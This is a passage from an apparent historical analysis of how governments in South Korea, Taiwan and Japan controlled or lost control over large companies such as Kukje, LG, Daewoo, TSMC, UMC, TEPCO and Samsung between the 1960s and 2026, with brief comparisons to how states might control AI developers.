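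The difference in the third row is largely due to who the lenders were. Like Yang's business, Sumitomo Metal relied on borrowed money, but its main bank belonged to the same private group. Yang's main lender took instructions from the government, so a dispute with the president was also a dispute with the bank.

The two cases differ in more than their political systems, so they are not a fair test of democracy against dictatorship. MITI wanted a temporary cut in steel production, while Chun wanted money and obedience, so Chun's government had more reason to go to extremes. Japan was also richer by 1965 and had dismantled most of its import controls. But the contrast shows why the fifth question matters even when nobody goes to court. Sahashi stopped partly because Hyuga's lawyers might file their suit, though they never did.

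In both Japan and South Korea, other companies gained when the state put pressure on one company. Five steelmakers wanted Sumitomo held to its quota, and several Korean groups acquired parts of Kukje. An account of state control that covers only the ministry and its target would miss these companies. The steel and shoe cases can only suggest what might happen with AI, but if a government cuts off one AI company's chips or loans, that company's competitors may be the first to benefit, and they may have asked the government to do it.

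## What democracy changed, 1987 to 2015

In December 1987 South Koreans elected their president directly for the first time since 1971. Taiwan's government had lifted martial law that July. In 1993 Japan's LDP lost power for the first time since its founding. Around the same time all three governments gave up many of the powers they had used to steer companies, especially their control of credit and foreign currency. Because these political and economic changes overlapped, it is hard to say which did more to change the relationship between state and company.

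Scholars also disagree about how much democracy changed these partnerships. Iain Pirie argued in *The Korean Developmental State* (2008) that Korea became a neoliberal state after its 1997 financial crisis, leaving investment to markets and mostly enforcing the rules. Elizabeth Thurbon's *Developmental Mindset* (2016) describes Korean officials who still saw building industries as their job and had found new financial tools for it. For the separation of state and company, the disagreement is about which could compel the other. Democracy may have separated them enough that each could refuse the other, or it may have reversed the old relationship and given companies power over the state, because elected politicians needed jobs, exports and campaign money that only a few large companies could provide.

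### Two Korean presidents on trial

Roh Tae-woo, a general who had helped Chun seize power, won the 1987 election with less than 37% of the vote because the opposition split. In October 1995 an opposition member of the National Assembly revealed that Roh had a secret fund in bank accounts under other people's names. Such money had become harder to hide after Kim Young-sam, who succeeded Roh in 1993, made real names compulsory for bank accounts that year. Roh apologised on television and admitted collecting about 500 billion won, then roughly $650 million, while president. Most of it came from companies.

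Prosecutors charged Roh and Chun with taking bribes. The Assembly passed a special law that let prosecutors charge them over the 1979 coup and the 1980 killing of protesters in Gwangju. In August 1996 a Seoul court sentenced Chun to death and Roh to twenty-two and a half years in prison. An appeal court reduced the sentences to life and seventeen years, and the Supreme Court confirmed them in April 1997. The courts also ordered the two men to hand over more than 480 billion won in bribes.

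The defence argued that the payments were political donations because nobody could show what each one had bought. The Supreme Court ruled that because a president's powers reached every company's business, a payment could be a bribe even if prosecutors could not link it to a particular favour. That reasoning fits the case of Kukje, the business group that Chun's government broke up in 1985 after its owner gave too little.

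The donors received light punishment. The court convicted Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee, but suspended his sentence, and Kim Young-sam pardoned him in 1997. That December Kim also pardoned Chun and Roh, who had served about two years in prison. The president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, a dissident whom Chun's regime had sentenced to death, agreed to the pardons. Korean courts could now punish corrupt bargains between presidents and companies, but they did so only after both presidents had left office, and with little lasting harm to the companies. Samsung's next major bribery case, twenty years later, implicated a president who was still in office.

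Chung Ju-yung, the founder of Hyundai and Korea's richest industrialist, complained publicly in 1992 about the money he had paid to presidents. He started a party that won about a tenth of the seats in the National Assembly that spring, and in December he ran for president and lost with 16% of the vote. Hyundai then had trouble borrowing from state banks, seemingly because he had run. In 1993 a court gave Chung a three-year sentence for spending company money on his campaign, although he did not go to prison.

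### The crisis of 1997

By the 1990s the largest chaebol depended less on the government's banks, because they owned insurers, securities firms and merchant banks and sold bonds. Once Kim Young-sam's government relaxed the rules, they and their lenders also took out short-term loans abroad. In 1994 the government abolished the Economic Planning Board, which had drawn up Park's five-year plans. But it did not replace the old controls with strict supervision of lenders, and by the end of 1997 the thirty largest groups owed, on average, more than five times their own capital.

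Companies obtained some of that credit through bribery. The steelmaker Hanbo collapsed in January 1997 with debts of about $6 billion, and investigators found that its chairman had bribed politicians and bankers to keep the loans coming. He was paying several people in a system that no single person controlled, which looks more like corporate capture than state command.

More groups failed during the year, foreign banks stopped renewing their loans, and in December Korea accepted a rescue of about $57 billion led by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). According to UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, the Asian countries in crisis all drew up restructuring plans under IMF supervision, with one agency to sort sound banks from failing ones and another to take over bad loans. In Korea the rescue left the state owning much of the banking system, so ten years after democracy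 arrived, a Korean president again controlled many of the lenders that the chaebol relied on.

### How LG lost its chip business

Kim Dae-jung, who became president in February 1998, wanted the chaebol to cut their debts and concentrate on fewer industries. His government pressed them to exchange whole businesses in what became known as the "Big Deals". Hyundai and LG both made memory chips and were heavily in debt. Merging their chip businesses would create a company with 17% of the world market, just behind Samsung's 19%, according to a report in the Dutch trade press, Computable's *LG Semicon spartelt tegen in fusieproces* (1998).

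Hyundai and LG could not agree on who would run the merged company. Tech Monitor reported that they kept missing deadlines set by the government and the creditor banks. On Christmas Eve 1998 Arthur D. Little, an American consultancy, recommended that Hyundai take control. LG found this unacceptable, and the government threatened it with financial sanctions. The Federation of Korean Industries, the chaebol's lobby group, proposed a slower merger, over about three years, starting with a joint research company.

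In early January, after meeting President Kim, LG's chairman, Koo Bon-moo, gave in and agreed to let Hyundai take over LG's whole chip subsidiary. Newlands reported that banks under government control had refused LG new credit and threatened to call in its existing loans. The president's spokesman said that Koo had been "tormented" before deciding.

Newlands also reported a widespread belief that LG would get something in return, rumoured to be control of Dacom, the country's second telecoms company. LG already owned about 30% of Dacom, but the rules barred it from buying more because it ran its own mobile network. The government lifted that limit later in 1999, and LG took control of Dacom. No published promise has come to light, so the link is plausible but unproven.

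LG had agreed to sell, but it wanted up to 6 trillion won and Hyundai would pay no more than half that. In late January the industry minister summoned the heads of both chip companies but could not get a settlement, according to Tech Monitor. About 7,000 of LG Semicon's nearly 10,000 workers marched through Seoul to demand written job guarantees for five to seven years, and both of the company's Korean factories stood idle. Hyundai paid 2.56 trillion won and received the shares on July 7, according to SK hynix's company notice *Hyundai Receives 91.22 Million LG Semicon Shares on July 7*. The price was less than the maximum Hyundai had said it would pay, so the analysts who expected LG to get a huge price were wrong.

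No law ordered LG to sell. In the Kukje case, the Constitutional Court had condemned putting pressure on a company through its bank, yet Kim's elected government used the same method on LG, even though Kim himself had suffered under Chun. LG did not challenge this in court. Still, it was in a much better position than Kukje had been. It kept its other businesses, bargained for months over the price and probably got Dacom as well. Its workers could strike and march, which had been dangerous under Chun. Kim's government could also publicly justify its policy, since taxpayers were paying to rescue the banks that had lent to these groups.

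It isn't clear that the government chose well. Hyundai's chip company nearly collapsed under its debts in 2001 and took the name Hynix. Its creditors ran it until the SK group bought it in 2012. Now called SK hynix, it is one of the main makers of memory for AI processors, while LG never went back to making memory chips.

### Daewoo

In the other main Big Deal, Samsung was to give its car company to Daewoo and receive Daewoo's electronics business. The swap fell through, and Daewoo collapsed soon afterwards.

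Kim Woo-choong founded Daewoo in 1967 and built it into what Asia Times' *Kim went from hero to zero at Daewoo* (2019) calls a "chips-to-ships" conglomerate. The group supplied more than a tenth of South Korea's exports in 1998. When the government told the chaebol to reduce their debts, most of the big ones at least began to, but Daewoo borrowed heavily through 1998, and the government and the creditors failed to stop it. Kim may have thought Daewoo was too big for any government to let fail.

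In July 1999 Daewoo had to ask its creditors for help with $47 billion of debt, and the government quickly arranged a bailout, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *S. Korea gets serious with its big businesses*. The creditors then broke up the group and sold its parts, including the car business, which went to General Motors. Daewoo's founder, Kim Woo-choong, left the country that autumn and did not return until 2005. In 2006 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for fraud that included inflating the group's accounts. An appeal court shortened the sentence, and the president pardoned him at the end of 2007.

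For more than a year, Daewoo defied an elected government that owned many of its lenders, which would have been almost unthinkable under Chun. But its size did not save it. Daewoo could not pay its debts and hid them in its accounts, so the government had a real reason to act, whereas Kukje's debts had only been an excuse.

The crisis also weakened the government's hold on the groups that survived. Kim Dae-jung's government told the chaebol to cut their debts to twice their capital by the end of 1999, and the strongest ones did. The government used its power over credit to make Samsung, LG and others safer borrowers, but it lost much of that power once they depended less on bank loans.

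### Why later governments went back to the chaebol

Every Korean president since 1987 has promised to help smaller companies. Article 119 of the 1987 constitution provides a legal basis for this, letting the state regulate the economy to prevent "the abuse of economic power" and to "democratize the economy" (quoted in *South Korea*, a country profile from HBKU, a university in Qatar). In *When old institutions pay off*, the political scientists Yang and Yun (2023) ask why so little came of these promises. Their main case is the chip policy of President Moon Jae-in, who governed from 2017 to 2022.

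In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to Korea of three chemicals that chipmakers need. Moon responded with a programme to make such materials at home and to bring small companies into the supply chain. Subsidies rose from 1.1 trillion won in 2019 to 2.6 trillion in 2021. Korea became less dependent on Japan, partly because Japan applied some of the controls loosely, importers found other sources and foreign suppliers invested in Korea. Korean companies also replaced some Japanese materials with their own, but chaebol subsidiaries and companies that the chaebol had bought played the key role in this. A parliamentary budget office found that 130 smaller companies had succeeded in producing materials and parts for chips, but that Samsung and SK Hynix had bought hardly any of these products.

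Yang and Yun accept the usual explanation, that the chaebol prefer to buy from their own subsidiaries, but they also blame the government. It needed quick, visible results, which the chaebol could provide. Moon visited a Samsung plant in October 2019 and praised a plan to invest 13 trillion won and cooperate with smaller suppliers. Every supplier that signed the cooperation agreement was already an exclusive subcontractor of Samsung. The government also chose 100 small companies as "hidden champions", and most of those that Yang and Yun surveyed had worked exclusively for a chaebol for at least ten years. A new ministry for small business proposed few laws and had little power compared with the industry and finance ministries.

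Yang and Yun call this effect "increasing returns". Each time a government works through the chaebol, it gets results it can show voters, so the next government finds it easier to do the same than to build up hundreds of unknown companies. They find similar deals under every administration. In hard times, presidents asked the chaebol for jobs and investment, and the chaebol asked for lower taxes and looser rules. Yang and Yun also cite the political scientist David Kang, who described the state and the chaebol under the dictators as each other's hostages because each could badly harm the other. They argue that democracy did not substantially change this alliance.

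Their evidence on who benefited is good, but it covers three years of one industry, and they admit that nobody can say how many small suppliers would have counted as success. One of their examples also looks weaker in hindsight. They write that the Fair Trade Commission lost its will to investigate how SK's chairman had acquired shares in a maker of silicon wafers. But in December 2021 the commission fined him and SK's holding company, which shows that it could still act against the head of a favoured group, although the courts later cancelled the fines.

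### How Taiwan's government founded TSMC and then sold it

Taiwan had no private groups as large as the chaebol. The government's most important partnership with business began a few months before martial law ended.

In 1985 Taiwan's premier recruited Morris Chang, who had run the chip business at the American company Texas Instruments, to lead the state laboratory ITRI. According to Quartz, Chang had no plan to found a company in Taiwan. A few weeks after he arrived, Li Kwoh-ting (K.T. Li), a minister without portfolio who promoted technology, asked him to propose a semiconductor company and say how much money it would need. In a 2007 interview, SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang*, Chang recalled having about four days to prepare.

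Chang saw that Taiwan had little strength in research, chip design, marketing or patents, and only some potential in manufacturing. He proposed a company that would make chips to other companies' designs and sell none of its own. Nobody had built such a "pure-play foundry" before, and it had few potential customers because most chip companies had their own factories. Chang hoped the foundry would lead engineers who could not afford a factory to start design companies.

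About 120 ITRI staff moved to the new company, which leased an ITRI factory and used a process ITRI had developed from its RCA licence. Chang estimated that this process was two and a half generations behind those of the leading companies. The government offered to pay for about 48% of the company through its Development Fund, on condition that Chang find a foreign chip company to supply better technology.

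Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest in TSMC. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, agreed to take 27.5%. According to the industry website SemiWiki, Philips paid $58 million, shared its patents and manufacturing technology, and installed the first chief executive. TSMC's *Important Contracts* lists a licence fee of NT$129.4 million to ITRI under a 1990 agreement, and payments to Philips of a percentage of sales on certain products.

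That left about a quarter of the shares, and officials asked some of Taiwan's richest families to buy them. Many had made their money in plastics, textiles or chemicals and knew nothing about chips. Miller's *Chip War* (2022) describes one businessman who turned Chang down after three meetings. The premier rang him, reminded him how well the government had treated him for twenty years, and told him, "You better do something for the government now." TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, says the private investors "had their arms twisted".

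TSMC was founded on February 21, 1987. The premier who made that call did not answer to a freely elected legislature, and the businessman depended on the state for much of his trade. But the pressure was milder than Chun's, and it was used to start a company rather than destroy one. Nobody arrested the businessman, and the shares he had to buy became extremely valuable.

The government began selling its shares in TSMC when the company joined the stock market in 1994. At a 2023 forum, Chang called the government "not a very willing investor", according to the transcript published by Abachy. According to Butler (2023), a journalist who took notes at the forum, Chang asked the government to stop selling when its stake was down to about 6%.

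The state fund held 7.4% of TSMC by November 2004 and was considering selling more to help cover a record budget deficit, the Taipei Times reported. Philips sold all its shares over the next few years. In July 2018 the fund held 6.38%, while depositary receipts, through which investors buy TSMC shares in New York, accounted for 20.6%, according to a TSMC annual report.

The fund still had a seat on the nine-member board in 2018, but its own votes were not enough to guarantee one. Under cumulative voting, that would have taken more than a tenth of the votes. The government had owned nearly half of what became Taiwan's most valuable company and had sold most of that stake for cash. State and company separated because the finance ministry needed money and the company no longer did, not because the government had set out to separate them.

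### The case against UMC's founders

The Taiwanese state could hurt a company without owning shares in it, as it did with United Microelectronics (UMC), the chipmaker that ITRI spun off in 1980. Taiwanese law forbade companies to invest in China, or to cooperate on technology with Chinese partners, without the government's approval. Officials feared losing the chip industry to a country that claims Taiwan as its own. Guidelines issued in 2002 set conditions for investing in Chinese chip factories.

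Hejian Technology opened a factory in the Chinese city of Suzhou with former UMC staff among its managers. In February 2005 investigators raided UMC's offices and the home of its vice-chairman, John Hsuan. The chairman, Robert Tsao, replied with an open letter in Taiwan's main newspapers. He admitted deciding to help Hejian but said that UMC had not invested in it, according to *UMC chairman denies doing wrong in letter to Taiwan prosecutor* (Clendenin, 2005). He said he helped because it would hold back SMIC, a rival in Shanghai, and because UMC might buy Hejian once Taiwan relaxed its rules.

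Two months after the raids, in a report that the legislature had requested, the financial regulator fined Tsao NT$3 million for failing to disclose UMC's ties to Hejian. In January 2006 prosecutors indicted Tsao and Hsuan for breach of trust and breaking accounting law. Both men had resigned from UMC's board that morning. UMC (2006) called the indictment "of a purely political nature". In February the economics ministry fined UMC itself NT$5 million.

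The courts did not back the government. In July 2007 an administrative court cancelled the ministry's fine, finding that UMC had given Hejian only technical help and that there was too little evidence of an investment, the Taipei Times reported. The ministry appealed. Prosecutors asked for two years in prison for Tsao and 22 months for Hsuan, but the trial court and the High Court acquitted both. The Supreme Court ordered a retrial, and in 2010 the High Court acquitted them again because prosecutors had not proved that UMC had lost money. Prosecutors then gave up. Taipei Times' *UMC founder no longer an ROC citizen* (2011) reported that Tsao had become a Singaporean, apparently out of anger at the long case.

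The case may have been political. Pan, in *How this leading Taiwanese chip guru made an astonishing U-turn*, writes that the deal had angered the administration of Chen Shui-bian, who was president until 2008. But the case continued for two years after Chen's party lost the presidency, which suggests that prosecutors had their own reasons for pursuing it. It also rested on an actual law, and Tsao had admitted part of the conduct.

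UMC survived, and in 2009 it moved to buy Hejian. Its founder had lost his chairmanship before any trial began and did not get it back after the acquittals. Chun's government had needed control of the banks to ruin Kukje's owner. Taiwan's prosecutors ended the UMC chairman's career with an indictment, although they owned no shares in the company, could not cut off its credit and lost in court.

### Japan's ministry without its old powers

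Japan was already a democracy, but its officials lost some of their tools for directing companies. MITI had lost control over most imports by the mid-1960s. Until 1980, every deal with foreigners needed government permission. A new foreign-exchange law that year allowed such deals unless the government objected. Large companies could then borrow abroad, and many repaid their bank loans.

The law also weakened the custom of informal guidance. The Administrative Procedure Act, which the Diet passed in 1993, the year the LDP lost office, bars officials from punishing a company for declining their guidance and requires them to put it in writing if the company asks. It would have covered Sahashi's 1965 threat to cut Sumitomo's coal almost exactly. In 2001 MITI became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and in 2007 a law stopped ministries from arranging jobs for their retiring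 officials, although officials could still find such jobs themselves.

Companies in trouble still turned to the state for help. In 2003 the Japanese government put about 2 trillion yen into Resona, a failing bank, took a majority of the voting rights and replaced the top managers. Resona had repaid the public money by 2015, so the state's control was temporary.

Elpida was Japan's last maker of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory. It combined the memory businesses of NEC, Hitachi and later Mitsubishi Electric. In 2009, after memory prices collapsed, METI approved a rescue under which the state-owned Development Bank of Japan bought 30 billion yen of shares. Elpida filed for bankruptcy less than three years later, in February 2012, and the state let the American company Micron buy it the following year.

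The rescue also led to a scandal. Close ties between officials and companies were not new, but courts could now punish them. In 2013 a court convicted a senior METI official of insider trading because he had bought Elpida shares in his wife's name before the ministry's plan became public.

The government was less willing to lose Renesas, which made the control chips in many of the world's cars. When the American investment firm KKR offered to buy it in 2012, a state-backed fund and a group of customers including Toyota made a competing offer. By the end of 2013 the fund owned about 69% of Renesas, enough to pass any resolution at a shareholders' meeting.

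The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) is the best case for studying control, because its relationship with the state changed direction within about a year. TEPCO ran the Fukushima nuclear plant that melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The safety regulator belonged to METI, which also promoted nuclear power. A former head of METI's energy agency had joined TEPCO as an adviser two months before the disaster, and left in April after public criticism. In 2012 a commission appointed by the Diet concluded that the accident resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". It found that regulators had let the company delay safety measures for years.

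TEPCO then owed far more in compensation than it could pay. In July 2012 a public fund put in 1 trillion yen and received just over half of the votes, plus shares it could convert to raise its holding above two thirds. A bankruptcy lawyer had just replaced the old chairman, and most of the new directors came from outside the company. The state could now appoint the directors of a company that had been able to weaken its own regulator before the disaster. That September the government set up an independent nuclear regulator.

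The balance of power between TEPCO and the state depended on the company's finances. Officials deferred to TEPCO when it was rich and took it over when it was insolvent.

### Did democracy separate them or reverse the relationship?

The five questions from the introduction show where the evidence from 1987 to 2015 supports each reading.

| Question | Evidence of separation | Evidence of reversal |
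|---|---|---|
| Can the state choose or remove the firm's leaders? | Only by rescuing the company, as at TEPCO, or by prosecution, as at UMC | Presidents pardoned business leaders whom courts had convicted |
| Can it cut off money, licences or chips? | Yes at LG in 1999, but hardly at companies with little debt | Politicians needed the chaebol's investment more than the chaebol needed credit |
| Can the firm refuse and survive? | UMC did, and LG survived the loss of its chip business | Samsung and SK rarely bought from the small suppliers that Moon wanted to help |
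| Can the firm buy policy? | Courts convicted two presidents of taking company money | The chaebol exchanged investment for tax cuts and looser rules |
| Can a court, legislature, press or electorate undo the arrangement? | Courts acquitted UMC's leaders, and a legislator exposed Roh's secret fund | Courts acted late, and pardons weakened their rulings |

The reversal reading is strongest on the fourth question, especially in Korea. President Roh Moo-hyun, a reformer, told business leaders in 2005 that power seemed to have already passed to the market. This is a striking statement from someone with a Korean president's powers, though a president who has failed to change the chaebol has a reason to make it. Even in Korea, companies could not remove a minister, voters rejected Hyundai's founder, and Daewoo collapsed despite its size. The evidence shows that a few companies became too useful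 for elected politicians to confront, which is far less than controlling the government.

The Taiwanese cases give little support to the reversal reading. The government sold its TSMC shares without coming under the company's control, and it took action against UMC's chairman when he defied it over China. Japan fits neither reading consistently, since TEPCO moved from one pattern to the other.

A company's finances predict the government's influence over it better than democracy does. LG in 1999, Elpida in 2009 and TEPCO in 2012 were short of money, and in each case the government gained a say in the company's future that it did not have over profitable companies. Debt had given Chun similar power over Kukje. Democracy seems to have changed how governments use such power and what happens afterwards. LG could bargain, its workers could strike, UMC's founders could go to court and win, and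 the Diet could publish an account of how its own government had failed. Some of these checks limited the damage, but they rarely stopped the government from acting.

The checks worked worst against deals that suited both presidents and chaebol, since neither had reason to complain and the small suppliers who lost out had no legal case to bring. No company or official reported the chaebol's payments to Roh Tae-woo, which came to light because a legislator found the accounts.

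If AI companies behave like these chip and power companies, and they may not, the state's power over them will depend largely on whether they make money. A developer that loses money on every model and relies on the state for computing power would be in LG's position in 1999. One that earns enough to build its own data centres would be closer to Samsung's position, and it would then be harder to know whether any politician still wanted to refuse it.

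## Bribery, impeachment and martial law in Korea, 2008 to 2026

By 2008 the largest chaebol could borrow almost anywhere, so a Korean president could no longer ruin one by telling its bank to stop lending. Presidents still had a lot of influence over business. They appointed the heads of state-owned companies and the chief prosecutor, and could pardon convicted chairmen. Their health ministers supervised the National Pension Service (NPS), one of the largest shareholders in most big listed companies.

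Three of the four presidents who governed between 2008 and 2025 were imprisoned. Lee Myung-bak (2008 to 2013) and Park Geun-hye (2013 to 2017) were jailed mainly for their dealings with companies, and Yoon Suk Yeol (2022 to 2025) for declaring martial law in December 2024. These years are a hard test of whether Korea's courts, legislators and voters can control a president who is close to business.

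### Jobs for the president's friends

Korean state companies build roads, ports and housing, and hire private firms to do much of the work. The president chooses their heads, and Koreans call outsiders who get these posts "parachutes". Lee Myung-bak had studied at Korea University's business school and run Hyundai Engineering & Construction, so his contacts were easy to trace. In a sample of 42 state companies, the number headed by people from the school or the firm rose from 3 to 12 after his election in December 2007.

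In *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions*, Schoenherr (2019) used these appointments to measure how much a private company gains when someone with ties to its chief executive takes over a state company. Of 630 listed companies, 59 had a chief executive from one of Lee's two circles. After the election, their public contracts grew more than those of other companies, by about 3% of their assets a year.

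That alone proves little, because Lee's government might have wanted more of what those companies build. Schoenherr therefore compared each private company's dealings with different state companies. The extra work came from the state companies whose new head belonged to the same circle. State companies that already had a Korea University graduate in charge before the election gave connected companies no more work than before.

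Construction contracts between people from the same circle were also about 40 percentage points more likely to run into delays, mistakes or financial trouble. Contracts signed just before a new head arrived had no more of these problems than usual, but their prices rose more often afterwards. So the new heads seem to have picked weaker contractors and then agreed to pay them more.

Schoenherr put the cost at roughly 32% of the value of the extra contracts, or 0.41% of GDP a year. This figure relies on American estimates of how long delays last and what they cost, so it is much less certain than the finding about quality, which comes from Korean contract records. Whoever was president, state companies also favoured firms whose heads had studied in the same university department as the state company's head. Lee appointed more people from his own circle to head state companies.

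None of this required an order or a bribe, so a prosecutor would have had little to charge. But Lee Myung-bak also took bribes, and in October 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed his 17-year sentence for bribery and embezzlement. Samsung had paid legal fees in the United States for a car-parts company that he secretly owned, and judges linked the money to his pardon of Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee, in December 2009.

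Such ties may matter less to the biggest groups. *Examining Political Connections to Study Institutional Change* (Jäger and Kim, 2019) traced the political links of 4,936 board members and found that chaebol did not benefit from two unexpected conservative victories in 2012, though personal ties to the candidates affected the share prices of small firms. Investors may have expected the chaebol to do equally well under either party, which would fit Yang and Yun's finding that every administration made similar deals with them.

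### Why KT and POSCO change their chiefs

KT, which runs one of Korea's three mobile networks, and POSCO, the country's largest steelmaker, were once state enterprises. The government sold its last POSCO shares in 2000 and its last KT shares in 2002, and neither company has a controlling family. Formally, they are as independent of the state as any company in Korea, but their chiefs have tended to leave when the government changes.

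Lim's *KT and POSCO Self-Renewal?* lists POSCO chairmen who had to resign under Presidents Kim Dae-jung, Roh Moo-hyun and Lee Myung-bak. The pattern continued under Park and Moon. Asia Economy's *The Parallel Theory of the President and the KT CEO* reports that prosecutors or police investigated four of KT's first five chiefs after privatisation.

Koo Hyun-mo's attempt to win a second term as KT's chief executive shows how a government can influence a company without directly owning shares in it. In December 2022 the board nominated Koo as the only candidate. The NPS, KT's largest shareholder with 10.35%, objected to the selection process, and President Yoon compared such a second term to appointing oneself, KED Global reported. The board scrapped the nomination, and Koo dropped his bid in February 2023.

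The board then chose Yun Kyoung-lim, another KT executive. Two international firms that advise investors on how to vote recommended Yun, but Hyundai Motor Group, KT's second-largest shareholder, objected. KED Global also reported a warning that Yun would have an uncomfortable relationship with the government, which regulates telecoms. Yun withdrew before the shareholders could vote, and KT had no permanent chief until August.

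The pension fund's 10% stake mattered because Koo's term was ending and KT had no large family shareholder to outvote the fund. Samsung's founding family gives its managers that protection. The stake would have been far too small to remove Koo mid-term, which takes a special resolution in Korea. KT's board also had to consider its licences and prosecutors.

The fund did have a reason to object, because Koo was on trial over allegations that KT had raised cash by buying and reselling gift certificates and had illegally given 437.9 million won of it to 99 members of the National Assembly, according to Asia Economy's *Goo Hyun-mo Finally Falls... The Continuing Ordeal of KT CEOs*. If the allegations were true, KT was trying to buy influence with politicians while politicians were influencing who ran the company.

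An interviewee in Asia Economy's *Publicly Owned Dispersed Companies with Strong Public Character* says that the fund's investment chief had only called for better governance, and that KT took this as a signal from the government because of what had happened to its earlier chief executives. That may be true, but it hardly makes KT look more independent, because a board that acts on what it assumes the government wants is easier to control than one that waits for an order.

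Biz Hankook reported that KT appointed a new chief, Park Yoon-young, in March 2026, under yet another president. A serious security breach the year before had given the board its own reasons to change chiefs. Who picks KT's chief still matters because KT and Samsung are both partners in the government's AI projects.

### Park Geun-hye and the two foundations

Park Geun-hye, the daughter of Park Chung-hee, took office in February 2013. That summer her senior economic secretary, Cho Won-dong, telephoned the chairman of CJ, a food and entertainment group, and said the president wanted its vice-chairwoman, Lee Mi-kyung, to step down. CJ's television channel had mocked Park during the election campaign. Lee Mi-kyung left for the United States in 2014. The public first heard a recording of one of Cho's calls in late 2016, and in 2018 a court convicted him of attempted coercion.

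CJ was vulnerable at the time because prosecutors had arrested the group's head, Lee Jay-hyun, the vice-chairwoman's brother, for embezzlement and tax evasion. He dropped his last appeal in July 2016, which made his conviction final and a pardon possible. Park pardoned him the following month.

In 2015 and 2016 companies from the big business groups gave 77.4 billion won, nearly $70 million, to two new foundations for culture and sport. The Federation of Korean Industries collected the money after requests from Park's office. Choi Soon-sil, a private citizen and old friend of Park's, effectively ran both foundations. Park's office also got KT to hire people Choi had recommended and to give work to an advertising agency she controlled.

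In October 2016 the broadcaster JTBC reported that it had found drafts of presidential speeches on a tablet computer that Choi had used. Hundreds of thousands of people then marched in Seoul week after week, almost entirely peacefully, and on some Saturdays the organisers counted more than a million. On December 9 the National Assembly impeached Park by 234 votes to 56. At least 62 members of her own party must have voted to impeach her.

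The Constitutional Court removed Park on March 10, 2017, by eight votes to none. It found that she had let Choi interfere in state affairs and had hidden this from the public. It also held that her requests had infringed the companies' property rights and freedom to run their business. The court had used similar reasoning in the Kukje case, but this time the president was still in office.

It is harder to judge whether the companies were victims who paid out of fear or partners who paid for favours. Criminal courts eventually treated the foundation money as the product of Park's abuse of power, but treated some of Samsung's other payments as bribes.

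### The Samsung merger

Lee Kun-hee had a heart attack in May 2014 and never returned to work. His son, Lee Jae-yong, needed to secure control of Samsung Electronics without buying many of its expensive shares. He owned about 23% of one Samsung company, Cheil Industries, and none of another, Samsung C&T, which held about 4% of Samsung Electronics. In May 2015 the two companies proposed to merge, with Samsung C&T's shareholders receiving 0.35 of a Cheil share for each of theirs.

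Elliott, an American hedge fund that owned about 7% of Samsung C&T, said the price was far too low for its shareholders. Two international voting advisers also recommended rejecting the merger. The NPS owned about 11% of Samsung C&T. It normally sent difficult votes to a panel of outside experts, but this time its own investment committee decided, and eight of the twelve members voted for the merger.

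The merger needed a special resolution, which required 66.7% of the votes cast, and it got 69.5% at the meeting on July 17. About 84% of the shares voted, so the NPS's 11% was worth a little over 13% of the votes. The merger would have failed without the fund's support, with about 56% if the fund had voted no and just under 65% if it had not voted.

Courts later found that the health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, had pressured the fund to approve the merger, and that the fund's investment chief, Hong Wan-seon, had let staff present an invented estimate of the merger's benefits. In April 2022 the Supreme Court upheld sentences of two and a half years for both men. The state had used a minority stake, which in theory belonged to future pensioners, to help a company's controlling family at the pensioners' expense. At KT, a similar stake helped push managers out.

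### Lee Jae-yong's eight years in court

Samsung also paid for horses and riding lessons for Choi's daughter, and gave money to a winter sports centre that Choi's niece ran. Prosecutors arrested Lee Jae-yong in February 2017, and that August a court sentenced him to five years in prison for bribery and related crimes. An appeal court halved and suspended the sentence in February 2018, so he went free.

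In August 2019 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower court. It counted about 8.7 billion won as bribes and held that Lee had implicitly asked for help with his succession, even though nobody could show that he had asked for a particular act. In January 2021 the lower court returned him to prison with a sentence of two and a half years. Moon's government paroled him that August, and Yoon pardoned him a year later, lifting a ban on his working at Samsung. The Justice Ministry cited the state of the economy both times.

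Yoon had been a prosecutor, and had led a team in the investigation that first jailed Lee. As president he needed Samsung's investment.

Prosecutors had also charged Lee in 2020 with manipulating share prices and accounts to push the merger through. The trial court acquitted him on all charges in February 2024, the appeal court upheld the acquittal a year later, and the Supreme Court made it final on July 17, 2025. The judges found that prosecutors had not proved that the merger's only purpose was to strengthen Lee's control of Samsung or that it harmed shareholders, and they excluded digital evidence that investigators had seized unlawfully.

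These results are compatible because one case concerned what Lee paid the president and the other concerned how Samsung valued and described the companies. Lee received a presidential pardon for his bribery conviction and kept his company, while Park lost her office over the scandal. Nobody undid the merger, which a civil court had already refused to annul in 2017.

### What pardons did

A Korean president can pardon a named person without the National Assembly's consent. Presidents have done this for business leaders so often that OECD (2018) listed it among the practices behind public criticism of the chaebol. Later presidents also pardoned Park and Lee Myung-bak, as Kim Young-sam had pardoned Chun and Roh.

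| Person | Sentence | Time in custody | Pardon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Kun-hee, Samsung | Three years, suspended | None | Lee Myung-bak, December 2009 |
| Chey Tae-won, SK | Four years | About two and a half years | Park, August 2015 |
| Park Geun-hye | 22 years in all | Four years and nine months | Moon, December 2021 |
| Lee Jae-yong, Samsung | Two and a half years | About 18 months | Yoon, August 2022 |
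| Lee Myung-bak | 17 years | About two and a half years | Yoon, December 2022 |

Apart from Lee Kun-hee, everyone in the table spent time in prison, which few Korean chairmen had done before. But the power to pardon gives a president something to sell. Judges linked Lee Kun-hee's pardon to Samsung's payments for Lee Myung-bak. The SK group paid about 11 billion won to Park's foundations within months of Chey's release, although courts did not treat that money as payment for the pardon. A chairman in prison and his company both have a strong reason to please the president, so a conviction that should have separated company and president can give them a new reason to deal with each other.

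### Martial law and the media

Yoon won the presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point, and his party never controlled the National Assembly. At about 10.30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, he declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of paralysing the government.

The *Martial law proclamation by the Martial Law Commander, Army General Park An-Soo* banned all political activity from 11 p.m., including that of the National Assembly, and put all media and publications under the Martial Law Command. Anyone who disobeyed risked arrest without a warrant, according to Newstapa's *S. Korean Martial Law, A Gag Order to its People* (2024).

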